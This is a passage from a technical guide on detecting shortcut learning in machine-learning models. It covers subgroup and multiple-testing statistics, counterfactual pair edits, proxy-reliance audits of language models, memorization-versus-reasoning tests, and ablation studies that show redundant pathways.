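With targeted collection, the new items may differ in more than the cue. For example, first X-rays tend to come from the emergency department, which has its own scanners and sicker patients. If possible, the agreement items should come from the same departments. Testers also should not choose items because the model got them wrong, since that would guarantee a low score.

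#### Testing many cells

The more cells a tester measures, the lower the worst one will look by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90 percent in all 64 cells, and each cell has 25 test items. Nearly nine times out of ten, at least one cell will score 76 percent or lower.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of cells. With 64 cells, the usual 5 percent becomes 0.08 percent for each. This makes the intervals about 1.7 times as wide, so the tester needs almost three times as many items to restore the original margin of error. It usually makes more sense to name a few important cells in the test plan and treat results from the rest as leads to confirm on new data.

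The correction matters when a tester claims that a particular cell is bad. A team that approves a model only if every cell's interval lies above its limit doesn't need it, because the model would still have to pass the test in any bad cell. The team does need enough data in each cell, however. If the model finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs without a drain, the Wilson interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent, which does not show that the model meets a limit of 85 percent. If it finds 180 of 200, the lower end of the interval just reaches 85 percent.

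Sahoo and colleagues report their subgroup results carefully. They give a Wilson interval for the error rate in each group, report no rate based on fewer than 25 answered images, and say that they did not correct their comparisons for multiple testing. They fixed their settings before the final test, and disclose that they had run an earlier version on the test images once. Their minimum of 25 is low, though, because with 25 images the margin of error at 50 percent accuracy is about 20 points.

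They also tested models that could decline to answer, setting a confidence threshold so that each of three models would answer about 80 percent of the images. With a common measure of confidence, the share answered in the least-answered Waterbirds group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. A group's accuracy can look good because the model skipped its difficult members, so the tester should also report the share of items answered in each group.

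### Several cues at once

Each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of cells, so five such cues and two possible answers give 2⁶ = 64 cells. A test set of 2,000 items would average about 31 items per cell, with far fewer in the rarest cells. If each cue is misleading on 5 percent of items, independently of the others, all five are misleading on only one item in 3.2 million.

Two cues are enough to cause problems. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a city or country background and, beside the car, an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, each of these cues matches the car 95 percent of the time. Both match in 90.25 percent of the images, only one matches in 9.5 percent, and neither in 0.25 percent.

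Li and colleagues tried several methods that use cue labels to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The table shows standard training and group DRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues studied, which trains a model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. Each accuracy is the average for the training mix minus the published drop.

| Training | Average, training mix | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
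|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

A misleading background lowers the standard model's accuracy by 15 points and a misleading object lowers it by 11, but the two together lower it by 69. Testing each cue separately, on items where the other cue is still helpful, would seriously underestimate their combined effect.

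Using labels for only one cue reduced the model's reliance on that cue but increased its reliance on the other. With object labels, the model lost almost no accuracy on misleading objects, but its drop on misleading backgrounds grew from about 15 to 31 points. Across four methods, the drop for the unlabeled cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Accuracy on images where both cues mislead still rose from 28 to 41 percent, so a developer who tracked only this worst group would have seen an improvement. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a separate drop for each cue and one for both together.

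The last row shows again why it helps to report the accuracies alongside a gap. With labels for both cues, the drop on misleading backgrounds shrank from 15.3 to 10.9 points, even though accuracy on those images fell slightly, from 82.3 to 80.7 percent. The gap narrowed because average accuracy fell by more.

Mikula and colleagues saw a milder form of this in question answering, where reducing one bias tended to increase the others slightly. Testers should therefore repeat the subgroup analysis for every suspected cue whenever developers change a model to reduce its reliance on one of them.

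With many cues, it helps to measure each one alone and then the few combinations most likely in deployment. Developers with enough data can also train on a finer split. Sagawa and colleagues trained a CelebA model on 64 groups, replacing gender with a related attribute (lipstick) and adding four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. It reached 78.9 percent accuracy on the worst of the original four cells, compared with 86.7 percent for a model trained with gender itself and 37.8 percent for one trained the usual way.

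### When conflict items are simply harder

A model can do worse on conflict items without using the shortcut. Doctors may leave small collapses untreated, so collapsed lungs without a drain could be harder to see than those with one. A model that looked only at the lungs would then miss more of the cases without a drain.

Human performance on the same subsets can help show how much of a model's gap comes from some items being harder. The question-answering dataset that Mikula and colleagues used has answers from three annotators, so they could measure how much human agreement fell on the items a shortcut could not solve. They found a considerable difference in difficulty for only one cue, the length of the answer, and most models relied on it about as much as people did. Radiologists could likewise read both kinds of X-ray without seeing the patient's record. If their accuracy fell by 10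 points and model C's by 58, difficulty would probably explain only a small part of C's gap. The comparison is imperfect because people and models don't always find the same images difficult.

An average well below 50 percent across the two conflict cells suggests that the drain, or something that goes with it, is pushing the model toward the wrong answer. A model that cannot read the difficult images has to guess. If it always guesses "healthy," it gets every conflict item with a healthy lung right and every one with a collapsed lung wrong, so its average is 50 percent. The average stays at 50 percent however often the model guesses "healthy," as long as the drain does not influence the guess. Model C averages 42.5 percent and model B averages zero.

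When the average is above 50 percent, the tester can compare conflict and agreement items of similar severity and image quality. Editing the drain in a single image avoids the problem because the lung stays the same.

### When a gap between populations has another cause

Suppose a model is less accurate for older patients. It may be using age as a shortcut, or the disease may look different in older people. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called ShorT to distinguish between these explanations. The test varies how much information about age a model encodes and checks whether the difference in performance between age groups changes too.

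The researchers began with networks that detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays. A probe that estimated age from the networks' internal features was off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained directly to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion networks therefore encoded some information about age.

They then fitted two curves against patient age, one for the chance of detecting an effusion in patients who have one and the other for the chance of a false alarm in patients who don't. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring direction. A value of 0 means no steady trend with age, and 0.01 means a change of roughly 10 percent per decade. The original networks scored between 0.01 and 0.02.

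For the main experiment, Brown and colleagues added a second output that predicted age from the same internal features. While the network learned both tasks, they multiplied the training signal from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number made the features carry more information about age, and a negative one made them carry less. They trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings, and excluded any with an AUC below 0.8.

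If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode less information about age should have lower separation. Error in predicting age should therefore correlate negatively with separation. To check the test, the researchers repeated it on two versions of the training data that left out selected patients.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | p-value |
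|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The correlation was strongest where age predicted the disease best and disappeared where age did not predict it, as it should if the test works. With the biased data, the model became less fair, but its average AUC rose slightly, from 0.882 with the original data to 0.901.

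How strongly a network encoded age would not, alone, have shown whether it relied on age. Among networks that encoded age about equally strongly, with age-prediction errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data.

In another dataset, Brown and colleagues tested whether networks that detect an enlarged heart use race as a shortcut. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair. The correlation between unfairness and the encoding of race was 0.469, with encoding measured by AUC, where a higher value means stronger encoding. Some of the fairer networks performed as well as the original, so here a developer could reduce the shortcut with little loss of performance.

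A skin-condition model gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much worse at recognizing acne in older patients. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on separation, so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause of the gap. They suggest that a condition may look different across groups, or that some groups may have poorer labels or images. If so, adding images of acne in older patients might help more than removing information about age.

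The acne result leaves open a weak effect of age. The correlation was −0.177 with a p-value of 0.075, not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. The researchers note that ShorT does not measure how strong a shortcut is. It can also mislead if the subgroups are small or if the training settings barely change how much age information the networks encode. Reducing that information may also remove useful signs of disease, and for effusion it lowered overall performance.

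ShorT also tests a training method rather than a single finished model. It needs the training data, labels for the attribute and enough computing power to train more than a hundred networks, so a hospital that bought a finished model cannot run it.

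## Counterfactual testing: changing one cue and holding the rest fixed

Subgroup analysis compares different patients, so a gap between two groups may come from something other than the cue. A counterfactual test instead gives the model two versions of the same item that differ only in the cue. Model C finds 99.1 percent of collapsed lungs with a drain and 30 percent of those without one, a gap of 69 points. If a tester erased the drains from the first group of X-rays and C then found only 60 percent of those collapses, about 39 points of the gap would come from the drain, because the lungs have not changed. The other 30 points would come from other differences between the groups, such as smaller collapses among the untreated patients.

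### Building and scoring the pairs

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a sample of agreement and conflict items, and make a copy of each in which only the cue is different.
2. Have someone who has not seen the model's answers check that each edited item looks realistic and decide what its correct answer is.
3. Run the model on both versions with the same settings, several times if its answers vary from run to run.
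4. Count the changed answers in each direction.
5. Repeat the test with a control edit, which alters the item about as much but leaves the cue alone.

Some edits, such as erasing a drain, should leave the correct answer unchanged, so it is a warning sign if the model's answer changes. Other edits, such as changing one number in a math problem, should change the correct answer in a way the tester can specify in advance, and it is a warning sign if the model's answer stays the same.

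The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes. The signed average effect also takes account of direction. For the drain, it is

(share of "collapsed" answers with the drain) − (share of "collapsed" answers without it).

If the model gives probabilities, the tester can average the change in probability instead, which also detects shifts too small to change an answer.

The next table shows why a tester needs both numbers. The tester runs three models on 200 X-rays without a drain, half showing collapsed lungs and half showing healthy ones, and then on the same X-rays with a drain added.

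| Model | Answers that change to "collapsed" | Answers that change to "healthy" | Flip rate | Signed effect | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the drain | 120 | 0 | 60% | +60 points | 0 |
| Changes in both directions | 60 | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the drain | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, 60 of the changes correct mistakes on collapsed lungs and 60 create mistakes on healthy lungs, so accuracy stays the same although the model clearly relies on the drain. In the second row, both kinds of lung have 30 changes in each direction, so accuracy is unchanged and the signed effect is also zero. Only the flip rate distinguishes this model from one that ignores the drain.

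### When irrelevant text changes the answers

Opposite changes also cancel out in real language models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 21,000 characters of meaningless text, made up of random words three to eight letters long, before benchmark questions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts.

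For each question i, they calculated

Δᵢ = (accuracy with the text) − (accuracy without it).

The average of Δᵢ over all questions is the change in the benchmark score. The average of |Δᵢ|, called instability, ignores the direction of each change. A third measure is the average drop over the 10 percent of questions whose scores fell most.

Taking absolute values stops random variation from cancelling out. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, with or without the text. Two sets of 20 answers will still differ in accuracy by about 12.5 points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both sets from the answers given without the text, and subtracted it from their results. The table shows the corrected figures for four of the models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

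| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Average absolute change | Average drop, worst 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected questions fell by almost 20 points. The last column is less certain than the others because the researchers picked those questions after seeing the results, and they caution that subtracting the noise does not make the estimate unbiased. The absolute change may be too low because each Δᵢ is an average over ten texts. If one text helps on a question and another hurts, their effects cancel in that average, and the absolute value cannot recover them.

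The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a tester cannot reuse a list of fragile questions from another model. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning step by step, its average absolute change on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop on the worst questions shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

Random letters are not a cue, because they do not predict the answer. These results therefore show how much answers can change after an edit that should not matter, not that the models use a shortcut. This is why step 5 includes a control edit. If swapping a cue flips 7 percent of answers and an irrelevant edit of the same size flips 5 percent, most of the flips may have nothing to do with the cue.

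### Removing, neutralizing and reversing a cue

The result also depends on what the tester puts in the cue's place. Suppose that marks from Mount Sinai raise a network's pneumonia score by 10 points compared with an unmarked image, and marks from NIH lower it by 10. A tester could edit a Mount Sinai image in several ways:

- Removal erases the marks, and the score falls by 10 points.
- Reversal replaces them with NIH's marks, and the score falls by 20 points.
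- Neutralization replaces them with something that does not favor either answer, such as a style of mark that both hospitals use equally often. The score should again fall by about 10 points, and the image has no blank patch where the network expects a mark.

The scrambling that Fisher and colleagues use to measure model reliance is a form of neutralization.

For some cues, removing the cue also reverses it. An X-ray without a drain suggests a healthy lung, so erasing the drain from an image of a collapsed lung makes the cue point to the wrong answer. To make the cue uninformative, the tester would have to hide whether there is a drain, perhaps by covering the same area in every image. That could also hide part of the lung.

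The way a test changes cues can affect its conclusion, as a long-running dispute about image classifiers shows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) used pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually named the animal that matched the shape, but standard neural networks usually named the one that matched the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert et al., 2025) suppressed shape, texture and color one at a time and measured how much performance suffered. It concluded that the networks rely mainly on local shape.

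Both results could be true of the same network. For example, a classifier might give 3 points to the animal matching the texture and 2 points to the animal matching the shape, then name the animal with the most points. It would answer "elephant" every time it was shown a cat with elephant skin. But if a tester removed the texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, "cat" would still get 2 points for shape and every other animal would get none, so the classifier would still be right. The conflict test would suggest complete reliance on texture, and the suppression test would suggest none.

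Both tests have weaknesses. The 2019 measure counts only answers that name one of the two conflicting objects. A network that answers "elephant" (the texture) 30 percent of the time, "cat" (the shape) 10 percent and something else 60 percent would get a texture score of 75 percent, although most of its answers named neither. Suppression can also damage cues it isn't meant to remove. For example, smoothing away a texture may blur edges that the network needs to recognize a shape.

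A tester who worries that a cue will mislead the model should reverse it. If the cue will instead be missing after deployment, for instance because a new hospital doesn't mark its X-rays, removing it is a more realistic test.

### How much reliance is warranted

If a model must never use a cue, changing that cue should have no more effect than a control edit. Other cues carry real information, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Warranted reliance on a cue is the amount its predictive value supports, measured against a stated reference.

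Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, based an audit on this idea. They had four language models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. In the main version, 12 numbers describe each patient. Eight of these, the task fields, always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentions. The researchers generated the data, so they could set how much the proxies added to the true risk, including nothing.

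The audit works like this:

1. The model sees 80 example patients with their risk scores, followed by a new pair of patients.
2. The researchers make two versions of the pair. In one, the higher-risk patient has the proxy values that he or she would have as a member of the first group, and in the other, those of the second group. That patient's task fields and the other patient stay the same.
3. The model chooses a patient in each version. It sees each version twice, with the patients in opposite orders, so that a habit of picking the first patient cancels out.
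4. The researchers calculate how much more often the model picks the edited patient when the proxies have the second group's values, which are the higher ones.

Their measure of reliance is this difference averaged over 99 pairs. Because the difference is signed, changes in opposite directions can cancel, so an average near zero does not prove that no choices changed.

Wu and Xiao ran the same swaps on two references and compared the model with each. The first is the true rule, which always picks the patient with the higher risk and so shows how much reliance would be right with full information. The second is a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same 80 examples that the model was given. The regression is told in advance that risk is a weighted sum of the fields and how noisy the scores are, but it has to estimate the weights, so it shows how much reliance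 this particular method could justify from the examples. They call reliance above the reference an excess and reliance below it a shortfall, provided that the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero.

The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in percentage points, as the researchers increased the proxies' contribution to the true risk.

| Weight of the proxies in the true risk | DeepSeek's reliance | Regression | True rule |
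|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 22.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.45 | 25.3 | 13.1 | 17.2 |
| 0.60 | 21.2 | 23.2 | 27.3 |

The swap has about the same effect in the first and last rows, 24 and 21 points, so an auditor who measured only that effect would see little difference between them. In the first row, the proxies predict nothing, so all 24 points are excess. In the last row, the proxies account for about a third of the variation in risk, and 21 points is close to what the regression supports. DeepSeek's reliance in that row is roughly right even though the model did not adjust to the evidence.

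The other models behaved similarly. When the proxies predicted nothing, reliance was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A model that adjusted as much as the regression would gain one point of reliance for each point the regression gained. Pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, the gain was 0.05 points. In two further runs, GPT gained 0.28 points (interval 0.05 to 0.53), so it may have adjusted somewhat, though far less than the regression.

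The models' accuracy rose as the proxies became more predictive, mostly because the correct ranking moved closer to choices the models were already making, rather than because the models learned. This explains 12 points of Qwen's 15-point gain.

#### The same accuracy with different reliance

The clearest comparison between accuracy and reliance comes from a version without examples. In that version, the proxies had social names, such as "neighborhood care access," and predicted nothing. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model picked the patient with the higher true risk.

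| Model | Accuracy | Reliance on the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.7% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 68.2% | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.7% | 15.7 |

The models' accuracies are within two points of one another, but their reliance differs by as much as 16.7 points. Sonnet and DeepSeek have the lowest and highest reliance, yet their accuracies are only half a point apart. With 99 pairs, each accuracy is uncertain by several points, so the models may not be equally accurate. Still, nobody could have guessed their order by reliance from these accuracies.

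With 80 examples and the same social names, Sonnet's reliance was 18.6 points, even though the proxies still predicted nothing. Its low figure therefore does not mean that it generally ignores such fields.

#### Ordered labels

Wu and Xiao suspected that the models were treating higher numbers as a sign of greater need. To test this, they divided each proxy's values into four equal-sized groups and labeled the groups either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contain the same information, so any reference based on that information is the same for both. The proxies predicted nothing, and the models again saw 80 examples.

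| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the ordered labels than on the arbitrary codes, though the interval for DeepSeek includes zero. The order therefore explains part of the excess but not all of it, at least for Qwen, whose reliance was still 10 points with arbitrary codes. An auditor can run the same check on any ordered field, such as an income band, without retraining the model.

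#### A result near zero

The researchers also tried the audit on real hospital records with Sonnet, which had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and how the patient had come to the hospital. Neither affected the risk score. When the researchers replaced them with values typical of patients of the other race, Sonnet's choices hardly changed. Over 1,200 pairs, its reliance was 0.2 points.

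The near-zero effect may mean that Sonnet ignored the fields, but the swap changed them for only 379 of the 1,200 patients. Even among those patients, the effect was only 0.5 points. The researchers then made a stronger edit that changed every patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, and gave Medicaid a real weight in the risk score. The true rule supported a reliance of 10.4 points, but Sonnet's was 40.3. Sonnet could therefore use the field and, for this contrast, gave it far too much weight. Without this second test, known as a positive control, the near-zero result would have been easy to misread. However, the control does not explain the earlier result, because it also changed the strength of the edit and which values appeared together.

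Leaving a field out can hide the same kind of effect. In a separate test of Sonnet with six fields, swapping the proxies had an effect of 13.9 points. An audit that omits the proxies from its prompts would miss all of it, because both versions of each pair would be identical.

#### Limits of the audit

Wu and Xiao describe the simulation as a simplified prediction task. They tested only one set of social names, and only one model on one set of real records. GPT's answers varied a lot between runs. The software that sent the prompts to Sonnet also added a hidden message, which was the same in every condition but could have influenced how the model interpreted the labels. The researchers did not test people, who may also read too much into ordered labels. Verdicts on individual conditions can change with the sample. In one condition, Sonnet showed a clear excess in one set of pairs but not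 in another.

The DeepSeek figures need particular caution because the model often changed its choice when the two patients swapped places in the prompt. When only the pairs with consistent answers were counted, its reliance on the uninformative proxies fell from 24.2 to 2.7 points. The researchers point out that discarding the other pairs may also discard those in which the proxies matter most. They also asked a later DeepSeek model for 20 answers to each prompt. Its reliance was 16.7 points when the proxies predicted nothing and 16.3 when the regression supported 23.2. The later model therefore relied on the informative proxies less than the regression supported, and it still did not adjust its reliance to how much the proxies predicted.

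The size of the gap also depends on the reference. In the last row of the DeepSeek table, the model is 2 points below the regression but 6 below the true rule. Outside a simulation nobody knows the true rule, so an auditor has to estimate a reference from data. For example, a hospital checking whether a model gives too much weight to age could add ten years to a patient's age and measure the change in predicted risk. It could then compare that change with the difference in actual rates between otherwise similar patients ten years apart in age. If the predicted risk rises by 6 points and the actual rates differ by 2, the excess is 4 points. This estimate can be wrong if the patients also differ in other ways that affect their risk.

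Warranted reliance is a statistical standard, so it does not determine whether a model should be allowed to use a cue at all. For example, a patient's insurer might be a good predictor of readmission, but a hospital could still decide that it should not influence who gets a call. The acceptable reliance on insurer would then be zero, regardless of how much reliance the regression supports.

### Recall or reasoning in language models

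A language model can answer a question about a document by reading the document or by remembering facts from its training. On a famous topic, both usually lead to the same answer, so accuracy cannot show which one the model used. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) separates them by replacing the familiar facts with invented ones. The method comes from GSM-Symbolic, which did this with fixed templates for short math problems.

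The researchers took the introductions of 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, and prepared 12 questions about each, for 1,200 tasks. Some questions only required finding a stated fact, while others required arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference. The researchers then made ten fictitious versions of every task by replacing the people, places, organizations, numbers and dates, but kept the structure of the document and the steps needed to answer the question the same.

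All nine models tested were less accurate on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points over all questions. The largest reported drop, 15.7 points, was for one small model on one type of question. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and the drop was statistically significant for every model.

Some answers changed in the other direction. The next table shows the changes as shares of all pairs, calculated from the accuracies and conditional rates that Tighidet and colleagues published.

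| Model | Accuracy, real facts | Accuracy, invented facts | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total changed | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 7.2% | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 12.4% | −1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 22.0% | −5.3 |

These are changes in whether the answer was right, because many questions have a different correct answer in the fictitious version. Llama has a smaller drop in accuracy than Sonnet but more changes in total. Some of these changes are probably unrelated to familiarity, since even meaningless text can change answers. A tester could estimate how many by comparing the fictitious versions of a task with each other, because none of them is familiar to the model.

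#### Why the gap does not reveal the mechanism

Tighidet and colleagues found that, on reasoning questions, only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the models' wrong answers on the fictitious versions matched the real fact. If the drop occurred because the models recalled the real answer instead of reading the document, their wrong answers should often match it.

A low match rate does not rule out all use of memory. Suppose a question asks how many years passed between two events. If a model remembers the real date of one event and reads the invented date of the other, its answer will match neither the real fact nor the document. The models might also recall answers only when they see familiar names, which the fictitious versions lack. The researchers tested this possibility with four models by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The match rate on reasoning questions was still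 2.0 to 3.2 percent, so simple recall of the final answer seems rare.

Other results give only hints about what else could cause the drop. Most models also did worse on questions that only required finding a stated fact, so part of the problem may be reading unfamiliar text rather than reasoning about it. On questions whose answers stayed the same in every version, replacing the names alone lowered the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B Instruct by 3.8 points, but replacing the numbers and dates alone had no clear effect. For Qwen3.5-35B, it was the numbers and dates that had a clear effect, a drop of 4.5 points. The accuracy of OLMo 3 7B Think did not drop more on documents whose names were more common in its training data.

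A gap between paired versions therefore shows that a model's answers depend on whatever the editor changed, but many mechanisms could produce the same gap. To narrow them down, researchers can make smaller edits, as Tighidet and colleagues did, or intervene on the model's internal activations.

It also helps to combine edits that should change the answer with edits that should not. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this with grade-school math problems that a model had solved without writing out any reasoning. In one version they changed a single number so that the old answer would be wrong, and in another they reworded the problem but kept its meaning. A model that had memorized the answer should still give it after the number changes, and one that had memorized the wording should fail on the reworded problem.

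The table shows their results in English for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model had ten attempts at each problem.

| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the old answer after a number changed | 32% | 20% |
| Gave the correct answer after rewording | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized some answers but mostly worked the problems out. The high scores after rewording show that the model did not depend on the exact wording, but they are weaker evidence that it had not memorized answers, because it could recognize a reworded problem and recall the solution.

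### When the edit is at fault

A model may react to signs of editing rather than to the cue. Erasing a drain can leave a smooth patch that never occurs in real X-rays, and the model may be responding to that patch when its answer changes. A control edit of the same size elsewhere in the lung would show how much such a patch alone affects the answer. Edits to text can make the story impossible. Tighidet and colleagues drew new numbers from limited ranges so that no historical figure would live to be 800. They also kept dates in order and totals consistent. If a document mentions 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers of injured and dead must add up to the new total.

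Even a realistic edit may change more than the cue. When Wu and Xiao gave the proxies social names instead of clinical ones, in prompts without examples, Sonnet's reliance fell by 20.7 points. But one of the new names was "community health index," and a higher value on such an index suggests a healthier patient, while the prompt said that higher values meant greater severity. The new names changed the meaning of the numbers as well as their social associations, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, came from caution about social information.

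Some side effects are harder to notice. In the same audit, the displayed numbers depended on the average of the whole simulated population, so changing one patient's proxies could shift the other patient's numbers by a hundredth. This happened in 5 of the 99 pairs. Leaving those pairs out made little difference, lowering DeepSeek's measured reliance in one condition from 22.2 to 21.3 points. A tester can catch such problems by automatically comparing the two versions of each item and listing every difference.

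The most serious mistake is to mislabel the correct answer. In the math experiment, about 10 percent of the number changes left the old answer correct. If the model solved all of those problems, about 10 of the 20 percentage points that looked like memorization when it wrote out its reasoning were correct answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on memorization. Human checking is slow but hard to avoid. For *MemoReason*, a language model drafted the questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them. Annotation took around 200 hours in total.

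Bad edits also limit how small a flip rate a tester can measure. The example test plan fails a model if swapping hospital marks changes more than 2 percent of its answers. If 3 percent of the edits accidentally changed the correct diagnosis, a perfect model would change its answer on those edits and fail. With clean edits, a tester who sees no flips in n pairs can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so around 150 pairs without a flip would show that the rate is under 2 percent.

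Whoever rechecks the edits should review the pairs in which the answer flipped and a random sample of those in which it did not, without knowing which pairs flipped. Rechecking only the flipped pairs and discarding those with a faulty edit makes the flip rate look too low, because it removes errors only from the pairs that count against the model.

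## Feature-level ablation: removing a pathway from the input or from the model

In an ablation, the tester removes a whole source of evidence, such as everything outside the lungs, and measures how well the model still performs. The tester can remove it from the input or from the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. A counterfactual test instead changes one cue and counts the answers that change.

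Ablations can support two different claims about a pathway. The pathway is necessary if the model does worse when the tester removes only that pathway, and sufficient if the model does well when the tester removes everything else.

| Method | What the tester does | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Covers part of every input | Necessary, if covering the cue lowers accuracy; sufficient, if accuracy stays high with only the cue visible |
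| Concept erasure | Subtracts from the activations whatever predicts a concept | Necessary, if accuracy falls |
| Switching off features | Sets some of the patterns in the activations to zero | Necessary, if accuracy falls |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run of the model into another | Sufficient, if the copy brings back the original answer; necessary, if a copy from an altered input destroys it |

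### Two pathways that can replace each other

Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs with 95 percent accuracy on a test set where guessing would give 50 percent. A tester removes the shortcut, then the intended feature, then both.

| | Intended feature available | Intended feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut available | 95% | 92% |
| Shortcut removed | 93% | 50% |

Removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by 2 points and removing the intended feature lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by 45 rather than 5. Either pathway alone is enough for nearly all of the model's accuracy, so removing them only one at a time could lead a tester to conclude that neither matters much. Removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by 2 points when the model can use the lung and by 42 when it can't.

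If a tester needs one number for each pathway, a fair choice is the average drop in accuracy from removing it first and removing it second. That gives (2 + 42)/2 = 22 points for the shortcut and (3 + 43)/2 = 23 for the intended feature, which add up to 45. But the averages don't show that the pathways are redundant, so it is better to report all four accuracies.

The 93 percent also doesn't prove that the shortcut is harmless, because a reversed cue could do more damage than a missing one.

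With ten suspected pathways, there are 1,024 combinations to test. Removing the intended feature first, and then also removing each suspected shortcut in turn, takes far fewer tests. Accuracy will drop sharply when the removed shortcut is one that can replace the intended feature on its own. This method will still miss two shortcuts that can replace each other, because it removes only one at a time.

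### Backup components inside the model

Redundancy is common inside language models too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up such a layer, and found that other components partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers.

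*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary." Three attention heads contribute heavily to that answer. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

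To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each component's effect twice:

1. Remove the component from the intact model and record how much the output changes.
2. Remove the main components, which the tester has to know already.
3. Remove the component again and record how much the output changes now.
4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew.

In the collapsed-lung example, the shortcut's effect grows from 2 to 42 points. On GPT-2 small, the ranking separated the eight known backup heads from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method finds backups for the particular components removed.

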